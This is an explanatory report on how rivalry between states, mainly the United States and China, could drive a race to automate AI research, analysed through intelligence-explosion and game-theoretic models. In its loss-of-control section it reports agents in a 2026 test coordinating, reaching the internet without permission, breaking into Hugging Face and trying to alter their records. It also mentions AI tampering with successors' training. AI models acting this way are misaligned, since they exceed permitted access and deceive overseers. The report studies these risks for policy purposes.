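# Arms races between states to automate AI research: time pressure, risk tolerance and the case for slowing down together

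## What automating AI research means, and why states might race for it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the research and development that produces better AI systems. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. They chose the problems, wrote the code, ran the experiments and decided what to try next. As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories and run many of the experiments. Full automation, in which the work needs no human labour, has not happened.

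Governments care about automating AI research because each generation of AI systems could build a better one, speeding up progress until years of advances fit into months or less. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. It could take the field past AGI, meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. A state with a slight lead might therefore end up very far ahead. A rival that expected this might hurry, accept risks it would otherwise refuse, or try to stop the leader by force.

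### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mechanism in detail. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper focuses on software (data, algorithms, code and training methods) because a laboratory can use better software in further research almost at once, while better chips must first be manufactured.

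The loop starts when a laboratory trains a system that does some research tasks faster or better than its staff. The laboratory runs many copies of the system, which enlarges its research workforce. The larger workforce finds improvements sooner, such as ways to train a more capable system on the same chips or to run the same system on fewer of them. The same stock of chips then supports more or better research labour, and the loop repeats.

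An automated research workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this could be perhaps ten times too high or too low. Today's frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes systems that are as good as human experts and cost no more to run than current ones. It also assumes that the size of the workforce depends on computing power, which strongly affects which states can take part.

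A feedback loop does not have to explode. Computer chips have helped engineers design better chips for decades without anything of the kind, partly because good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. The quantity that captures this balance is the returns to research effort, *r*. In the model behind it, software quality $A$ grows with research labour $E$ according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

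where $\lambda$ measures how strongly extra labour speeds research up and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation the labour consists of AI systems, so $E$ grows in proportion to $A$. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$, through the larger workforce, and divides it by $2^{\beta}$, because the remaining ideas are harder. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is *r*.

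When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. At exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. While *r* is above 1, each takes less time than the last. *r* cannot stay above 1 forever, because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how far off those limits are.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI and got central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Software improvements now double the efficiency of training roughly every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's rate takes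 about five weeks.

The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values at which progress fades. The data also come from years in which computing power grew very fast, so the estimates may attribute to researchers progress that came from the extra computing power. The $\lambda$ of 1.40 seems to be a result of this. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, which doesn't match most people's experience of large teams. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out gains made after a model's initial training, and because one brilliant system may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

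### What could slow it down

Chan and colleagues list four frictions. *r* already includes one of them, diminishing returns. The calculation leaves out the other three, and any of them could invalidate the 17-month figure even if *r* is well above 1.

Computing power is probably the most important limit. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and a software-driven explosion looks impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Whether they do is an open question. Laboratories can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, but the benefits of some ideas appear only at full scale. Data is a related limit, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace past 2028. In coding and mathematics, developers get round this by training models on problems whose answers a computer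 can check, but in biology the feedback comes from slow and expensive laboratory work.

Some tasks also resist automation. If AI did 95% of the work instantly, the remaining 5% would determine how fast research moved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) replies that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that people who no longer do that part can steer far more projects at once. This seems right, but it implies a large speed-up, not necessarily an explosion. Theoretical work cited by Chan and colleagues finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will continue to resist automation.

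The last friction is the wait for models to train. A frontier training run can take three months or more, and a thousand extra researchers do not shorten it. Laboratories can keep improving a model after its main training run, or train more efficiently, but it's unclear how much either helps.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI multiplied their output by about four, which the company suspected was also somewhat high.

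Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year. "Led" means roughly that the model did most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. Over 90% of the work reached at least the level of "collaboration", and none of it was fully autonomous. Because Claude rated its own share of the work, the ratings may be biased, but bias would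 probably distort the 26% figure more than the rise since early in the year.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, agent-workdays were still fewer than human workdays. OpenAI believes it has built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. But people still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Agent-workdays also measure the effort that goes into research, so they don't show how much faster it produces results.

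The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck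 that would stop it over the next year.

The doubling is reasonably well supported, at least for this one company, but its cause is harder to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress has also sped up before for other reasons, at a time when AI systems were not leading much research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time that laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

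If METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates the size of this effect in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*; Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Capabilities depend on software and on training compute, so doubling overall progress through software alone requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by a factor of four to nine. Allowing for ideas having since become harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of twelve. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's self-described naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but only if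 none of the frictions above slows it.

There is also evidence that the systems are still uneven. A 17 November test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top its capability index. Chan and colleagues judged in September that automation had not yet made progress self-sustaining, though newer systems were probably close to doing so.

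### Why a lead of a few months could grow

Suppose two states follow the same path, with one 4.5 months behind the other. Before the acceleration, software quality doubles every 4.5 months in both, so the leader's software is always twice as good. Now suppose each state fully automates its AI research when it reaches the same level. Using the figures from Chan and colleagues, the first doubling after that takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before.

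| Months since the leader automated fully | Leader's doublings since then | Laggard's doublings from the same starting level | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 times |
| 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 times |
| 12.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 times |
| 17 | 9 | 4 | about 30 times |

The laggard stays 4.5 months behind the leader throughout, but by the end that gap covers five doublings, which would have taken nearly two years at the old pace.

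This depends heavily on *r*. At *r* = 1 the advantage stays at two, and below 1 it shrinks. The calculation also assumes that the laggard has as many chips as the leader and copies nothing, and it measures software quality, which is quite different from military power. People also dispute whether a real lead would last or could serve as a weapon. But a government could still worry about the result in the table's last row without being confident in it.

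### What states have to fear

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind, even if neither side wants a conflict. AI lends itself to this because outsiders find it hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, so two governments can look at the same situation and disagree about who is ahead.

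Anthropic's reporting shows how much more a developer can know about its progress than the public does. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have passed it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, but that the unreleased models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) A foreign government would normally know less than METR did. If it has to guess, it is safer to assume that its rival is further along than it looks, but acting on that assumption gives the rival the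 same reason to hurry.

States might race to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others, or to stop a rival from gaining one. Chan and colleagues suggest that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rendall and colleagues collect several fears, including AI that finds an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, and an impenetrable missile defence. Either would undo the nuclear deterrent on which the great powers rely. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike, they argue, could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

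Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people can no longer correct. Chan and colleagues argue that automating research makes this more likely, because people who do less of the work have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. A system with the wrong aims could also tamper with the training of its successors. There was a small-scale precedent in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. OpenAI regained control, but Chan and colleagues think that losing control of much more capable systems could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction.

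Winning the race doesn't protect a state against that. But checking a system before using it to build the next one takes time, and a state that fears a rival gaining a decisive advantage will be tempted to use that time to stay ahead instead.

### Why the United States and China, and what others can do

Most writing on the subject assumes two players, the United States and China. The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and has by far the most computing power. China has the strongest set of laboratories outside America, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, but they have much less computing power. The two countries are also military rivals, and American politicians describe AI as a contest between them. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire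 AGI. They doubt that China is determined to race to superintelligence. Whether the two countries are racing depends on what they do.

No other state has both the chips and the laboratories to run the feedback loop at the frontier alone. Britain comes closest on talent, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it and controls its chips. Other countries have leverage over the supply chain. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, so the Dutch and Taiwanese governments can choose whether to slow a racing state down. States with cheap energy can host data centres. Nuclear-armed states can threaten any state that seems about to pull far ahead, and Chan and colleagues suggest that countries might work together to deter a sudden scale-up of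 automated research. None of this gives a smaller state a way to catch up once an acceleration has begun, so its influence is probably greatest beforehand, while the two larger states still need its machines, chips or signature on an agreement.

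## Formal models of when a state cuts corners on safety

How much safety checking a state gives up to stay ahead depends on the size of its lead, what it knows about its rival and how bad it thinks losing would be. Game theorists have built models of how these factors interact. The models are more useful for finding out which changes would make a race more dangerous than for estimating how likely a disaster is, because nobody has measured most of their inputs.

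### How a small lead pushes the leader into taking risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out a model that later work has extended. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability $s$, whatever safety levels the losers chose, and otherwise ends in a disaster that harms everyone.

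A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between them. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two states that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety level $s$, the laggard can overtake only by going just below $s-\Delta$. Overtaking is then worth about $s-\Delta$ to the laggard, since that is its chance of success, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The laggard holds back if

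$$(1-e)s \ge s-\Delta, \quad\text{which means}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing its place, so it chooses $s=\min(1,\Delta/e)$. The chance of disaster is whatever remains:

| Leader's advantage | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Capability and safety are on the same scale in this model, so an advantage of 0.2 means the laggard could catch up with a completely careful leader by giving up a fifth of its own safety.

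The leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster because the laggard would overtake it if it were more careful. Suppose that enmity is 1, the advantage is 0.2, and the leader tries a safety level of 0.5. The laggard can then win with a level just under 0.3. It would do so, because that gives it a just under 30% chance of success, and it places no value on the leader's success. The leader is secure only once it has dropped to 0.2, where the laggard could pass it only by abandoning every precaution and making disaster certain. The laggard creates this danger by being close enough to overtake, even though it never deploys anything.

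At any enmity below 1, both states would be better off if the leader were more careful and the laggard did not take advantage of it. But the laggard cannot credibly promise this, because it would gain by breaking the promise.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give two reasons why enmity might be high. The states may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing would threaten even a state on fairly good terms with the winner. Bitter rivals building slightly better fighter jets have little reason to cut corners on safety, because losing would do them little harm. A government's enmity, $e$, therefore depends directly on what it believes AI can do. If it expects superintelligence to give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, its enmity will be close to 1 whatever it thinks of the other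 side's intentions. If it agrees with the analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues who think espionage would soon wipe out any lead, its enmity will be much lower.

### What states know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; or all teams know everyone's. A team that knows only its own capability takes the biggest risks when it is weak, because it expects to be behind. If everyone's capability is public, a team takes risks when its nearest rival is close in capability, however strong both are.

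The paper's formulas give the average chance of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere in a given range:

| Enmity and range of capabilities | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, range 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, range 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest of the three. A team that has no idea where it stands would give up safety for only a small and uncertain gain, so it mostly doesn't. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. It describes 2026 poorly, because laboratories now measure their own progress week by week. The relevant comparison is now between the other two columns, and which of them is safer depends on the parameter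 values.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found out what decides it. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the scores of two states after each has paid for its precautions, the first state wins with probability

$$\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1)+\exp(mk_2)}.$$

The number $m$ measures how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably the higher score wins. With a score 0.1 higher than its rival's, a state wins 52% of the time if $m$ is 1, 65% of the time if $m$ is 6 and 99% of the time if $m$ is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because dropping a precaution raises a state's chance of winning by more. As $m$ approaches infinity, the leader's safety level again becomes $\min(1,\Delta/e)$, so Armstrong and colleagues' result is the limiting case in which luck plays no part.

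Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects in this model. States that turn out to be far apart compete less, because the laggard sees that cutting corners won't let it win, while states that turn out to be close cut corners drastically. When a race is not very decisive, the first effect is larger and openness reduces the risk. In a highly decisive race, the second effect can be larger, so that openness increases the risk. In the simulation that Emery-Xu and colleagues report, with an enmity of 0.9, openness starts to increase the risk at a decisiveness of about 6.

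Their historical examples are suggestive but weak tests. They note that Argentina and Brazil could build nuclear weapons but have chosen not to race against states known to be far ahead. Their example of the alarming effect is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 pushed the United States to speed up a satellite programme it had been neglecting. But a failed satellite launch endangers hardly anyone outside the launch site, so Sputnik is little evidence of whether a state in a hurry would risk a shared catastrophe.

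Which side of the switch AI is on depends on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with the late stages of research, when scientists understand how effort turns into results. In 2023, they warned that hype about rapid and certain progress could cause needless risk-taking, and they cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. That was reasonable advice then, but the pace of automation since makes it harder to dismiss fast progress as hype. If the returns to research effort *r* are above 1, so that a lead of a few months in automated research grows by itself, the state behind has less time to catch up by luck and the race becomes more decisive. In that case, announcing that two states are nearly level could be very dangerous.

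The model's case for secrecy is limited to states that have no agreement and choose once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that in a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, where rivals keep choosing how fast to go, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Secrecy may therefore lower the risk between states that will race regardless, but raise it between states that might otherwise hold back together.

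### When the laggard gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses a safety level once. In reality a state can also wait, and what it learns while waiting may let it build the same system more safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that decide when to deploy a risky technology while still learning how to limit its dangers. The state that is behind knows less, so it has to take a bigger risk to get the same performance.

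A laggard with moderate enmity, or one too weak to have much chance of winning, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is not too far behind, it cuts corners on safety to gamble for the advantage. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk.

Suppose, for example, that a lagging state has a 20% chance of winning if it waits until the technology is safe. If it deploys now, there is a 30% chance of disaster and, if disaster is avoided, a 60% chance that the state wins.

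| Laggard's situation | Value of waiting | Value of deploying now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, enmity 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.56 | Wait |
| Behind, enmity 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 | Gamble |
| Level with its rival, enmity 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | Wait |

The values use Armstrong and colleagues' scale. In the last row, the lagging state has caught up, which raises its chance of winning by waiting to 50% and makes waiting the better choice. The comparison understates this effect, because a state that has caught up knows more and could deploy more safely. A laggard with much weaker technology would also wait. If its technology worked only 10% of the time when it didn't cause a disaster, deploying at enmity 1 would be worth only 0.07.

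So a rival is dangerous when it is capable, desperate and running out of time. If this is right, holding a rival back could make things worse if it left the rival close enough to gamble but too far behind to win by waiting. Helping that rival catch up could reduce the danger. But the same help could make a rival with no chance of winning capable enough to gamble, so an outsider would need to know which kind it was dealing with.

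There is now a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between "Safe" development, which moved them forward one step, and "Unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

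The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and people's general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, which is decent evidence that one player's risk-taking encourages the other's. The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks, the effect in the paper's title, is rather thin. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and it seems to have disappeared among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. Choosing Unsafe also risked a setback only for the player who chose it, not for the opponent.

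### When safety research backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that research that makes a technology safer may do less good than expected, or even increase the total risk, when states are holding back from the most dangerous version of that technology. This happens through risk compensation, in which people take more risks when each risk gets smaller, as a driver might go faster in a car with better brakes.

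Suppose a state can deploy either a cautious system or a powerful one. The cautious system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance of beating the state's rival. The powerful system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and, if it doesn't, an 80% chance of winning. With an enmity of 0.5, the cautious system is worth 0.735 to the state and the powerful one 0.72, so the state chooses the cautious one. Then researchers cut the powerful system's chance of disaster from 20% to 15%. This raises its value to 0.765, and the state switches. Making the powerful system safer has therefore raised the chance of disaster from 2% to 15%. That chance won't fall below its original level until researchers get the powerful system's risk below 2%.

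At an enmity of 1, the same research helps. The state would have deployed the powerful system anyway, since it values that system at 0.64 and the cautious one at 0.49, so the improvement lowers the risk by five percentage points. Partial advances in safety are therefore most likely to backfire between states that are on tolerable terms and still choose the cautious system.

Automated AI research seems to fit this pattern well. A laboratory might refuse to let AI systems run experiments unsupervised because it can't detect sabotage, then allow it once it has a monitor that catches most attempts. Whether that is a net gain depends on how good the monitor is and how much more work the laboratory hands over because of it. A safety technique's effect on a fixed system is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a race. Safety research can still be worthwhile, because states would often go ahead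 without a modest improvement, and large enough improvements reduce the risk even when states respond by taking more risks.

### Why a government might accept a double-digit risk

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that competition could lead a government to accept even a 20% chance of killing everyone. They cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to communism was worse than risking nuclear war. They argue that similar reasoning could push officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. If several powers reasoned this way, each would add its own risk to the total, and they compare the result to a global game of Russian roulette.

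For contrast, they cite the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. The test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower.

Taken literally, "better dead than Red" means an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their model. But a state can have a double-digit risk tolerance at a much lower enmity. If it will certainly lose by being careful, and certainly win by hurrying unless there is a disaster, it should accept any risk of disaster up to $e$, which is 10% at an enmity of 0.1. If hurrying only raises its chance of winning from 35% to 65%, the highest risk it should accept falls, though not very far, to 18% at an enmity of 0.5 and 3% at an enmity of 0.1. The 3% is still ten thousand times Compton's limit.

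A reckless rival makes this worse. Suppose the rival is about to win and will run a 10% risk of disaster in doing so. Losing is then no longer safe, so even at a low enmity of 0.1, a state should accept a risk of up to 19% to win instead. If the rival reasons the same way about that 19%, it should accept up to 27%.

The risk a leader will tolerate depends mainly on how bad they think losing would be compared with extinction. A leader who cares about all future generations might think extinction thousands of times worse than living under a rival's dominance, which would put $e$ below 0.001 and make the tolerable risk tiny. One who thinks mainly about their own country over the next few decades could easily set $e$ at 0.3. Hendrycks and colleagues don't show that any leader has made this calculation about AI, and a slogan is weak evidence of what a government would do when it had to choose.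 But the arithmetic makes their prediction more plausible than it sounds, because it requires only ordinary levels of rivalry.

They also say that, without coordination, whether a state starts fully automated AI research will depend on how likely it thinks it is to lose control. A state's estimate of the risk therefore matters at least as much as its tolerance for risk. A government that would refuse a 10% risk may still go ahead if its advisers put the risk at 1%.

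### Why the models disagree

Greater enmity never makes a race safer in any of the models, and it often makes the race more dangerous. The models differ on whether a close race is worse than a lopsided one, and on whether safety research always helps.

Armstrong and colleagues find that a closer race is never safer when capabilities are public. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that capable states cut corners when they can see a rival close behind. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer. The results differ because the models treat being behind differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a laggard is slower but just as good at safety as the leader, and nobody learns anything by waiting. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard understands the technology less well, which makes its attempts to win more dangerous, and catching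 up gives it a reason to be patient.

Real AI development has features of both models. A state that has spent longer with a system should know more about how it fails, which fits the model by Stafford and colleagues. But waiting is attractive to the laggard only if it still has a chance of winning afterwards. If automated research makes the leader's advantage grow, the laggard loses more ground with every month it waits, and even two states that are level may be unwilling to wait for safer methods. An intelligence explosion would therefore probably make the race more like the one Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which the main danger comes from having a close rival.

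The disagreement about safety research has a similar cause. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team picks its chance of disaster directly, so a safety advance can only reduce how much precautions slow a team down. This has the same effect as making capability matter more relative to corner-cutting, which reduces the risk in all three information cases. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an advance can also lead a state to move up to a version it had been avoiding. This assumption seems more realistic, since governments and laboratories decide whether to deploy particular systems rather than choosing a level of risk directly.

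### What the models leave out

All three models treat a state as one player with one set of preferences. In one version of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, and a democracy then chooses a lower safety level when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. This assumption is based on how democracies treat casualties in war and may not hold for a danger that voters can't see. None of the models includes elections, rival ministries or a leader who would personally lose more from defeat than the public would.

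Companies are a bigger omission. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide how carefully to test their systems while racing one another as well as China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues which found that splitting an AI industry among more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. A government might therefore be cautious about the risk and still end up with a low level of safety because its companies chose it.

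Armstrong and colleagues allow for more than two teams. When enmity is 1, capabilities range from 0 to 2 and all information is public, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. But extra teams make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Every team in the model feels the same enmity towards every other. The model has no allies, and no bystanders like the Netherlands or Taiwan that could slow the racers down. Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose that America would have run smaller risks over the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain, which is hard to represent with a single value of enmity, $e$.

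The models also assume that states agree about how dangerous a given level of caution is, but people disagree widely about this for AI. A state that underestimates the danger will cut more corners without realizing it is taking a bigger risk, and cutting corners makes it more likely to win. The winner is therefore likely to have underestimated the danger, and reducing enmity between states would do little to correct that error.

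## Formal models of whether racing is rational

The models of corner-cutting assume that states are already racing. But a state also has to decide whether to race at all, which depends on what it expects its rival to do. People who think a race is unavoidable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Their critics think AI is closer to a trust dilemma, in which a state does best by holding back as long as its rival does too.

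In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the following numbers for the two games. Each number is what one state gets, and only the ranking of the numbers matters.

| State's choice | Prisoner's dilemma, rival holds back | Prisoner's dilemma, rival races | Trust dilemma, rival holds back | Trust dilemma, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

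In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither state could do better by changing its own choice alone.

The trust dilemma has two equilibria. If both states hold back, neither wants to break away, because a state that races alone gets 3 instead of 5. But if both are racing, neither wants to stop alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

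Two states can end up racing and regretting it in either game, so an observer can't tell from the race alone which game they are in. The difference matters for policy because an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties that make racing unattractive, while one in a trust dilemma mainly needs each side to believe that the other will keep it.

### How large the shared risk has to be

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), gives a condition for telling the games apart. Each state develops AI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. The state that builds AGI first gets $A$, and the other gets a smaller amount $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower state comes first with probability $x$, below one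 half. If either or both accelerate, each state loses $c$, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline pace. Accelerating raises a state's chance of being first from 0.5 to $1-x$. Mutual restraint is stable if this gain is worth less than the shared cost:

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) < c.$$

If $A=100$, $B=20$ and $x=0.3$, a state gains 0.2 × 80 = 16 by accelerating, so the shared cost must exceed 16 to keep both states at the baseline pace. If AGI spread so quickly that the loser got 80 instead of 20, a cost just above 4 would be enough.

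If the rival accelerates, the state incurs $c$ whatever it does, so $c$ doesn't affect its decision and accelerating is again worth 16. A state in this model therefore always accelerates if its rival does, however dangerous that is. This result depends on Abraham and colleagues' assumption that one accelerating state is as dangerous as two, which they acknowledge as a limitation. If a second accelerating state added more than 16 to the expected cost, that state would do better to hold back. Two hurried projects are probably more dangerous than one, since either could go wrong, but nobody knows by how much.

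The report also models many rounds, each of which might produce AGI, with both states earning something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is far off. Suppose $c$ is 10 in the example above, so that a state that breaks away gains 6 on balance if AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 5% per round, restraint is stable as long as steady development earns about 0.3 more per round than breaking away. If the chance is 50%, steady development has to earn 6 more. Steady development may well earn less than breaking away, because an AI company that moves faster usually has better products to sell.

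The threat of retaliation can help states sustain mutual restraint. Each state could threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. If AGI is far enough off, this works as long as each state does better in the meantime under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration. But it takes time to notice that a rival has accelerated and to respond. An intelligence explosion might leave too little time, so an agreement that relies on retaliation would be much easier to keep before one begins.

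Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about repetition. In Root's model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but in a single round both choose sabotage. Repeating the game makes their rivalry worse, as does adding decisive new weapons or the possibility of a preemptive strike. Cooperation can become possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation. The two papers differ on whether repetition helps, but in both, a shared risk can give rivals a selfish reason for restraint.

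### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

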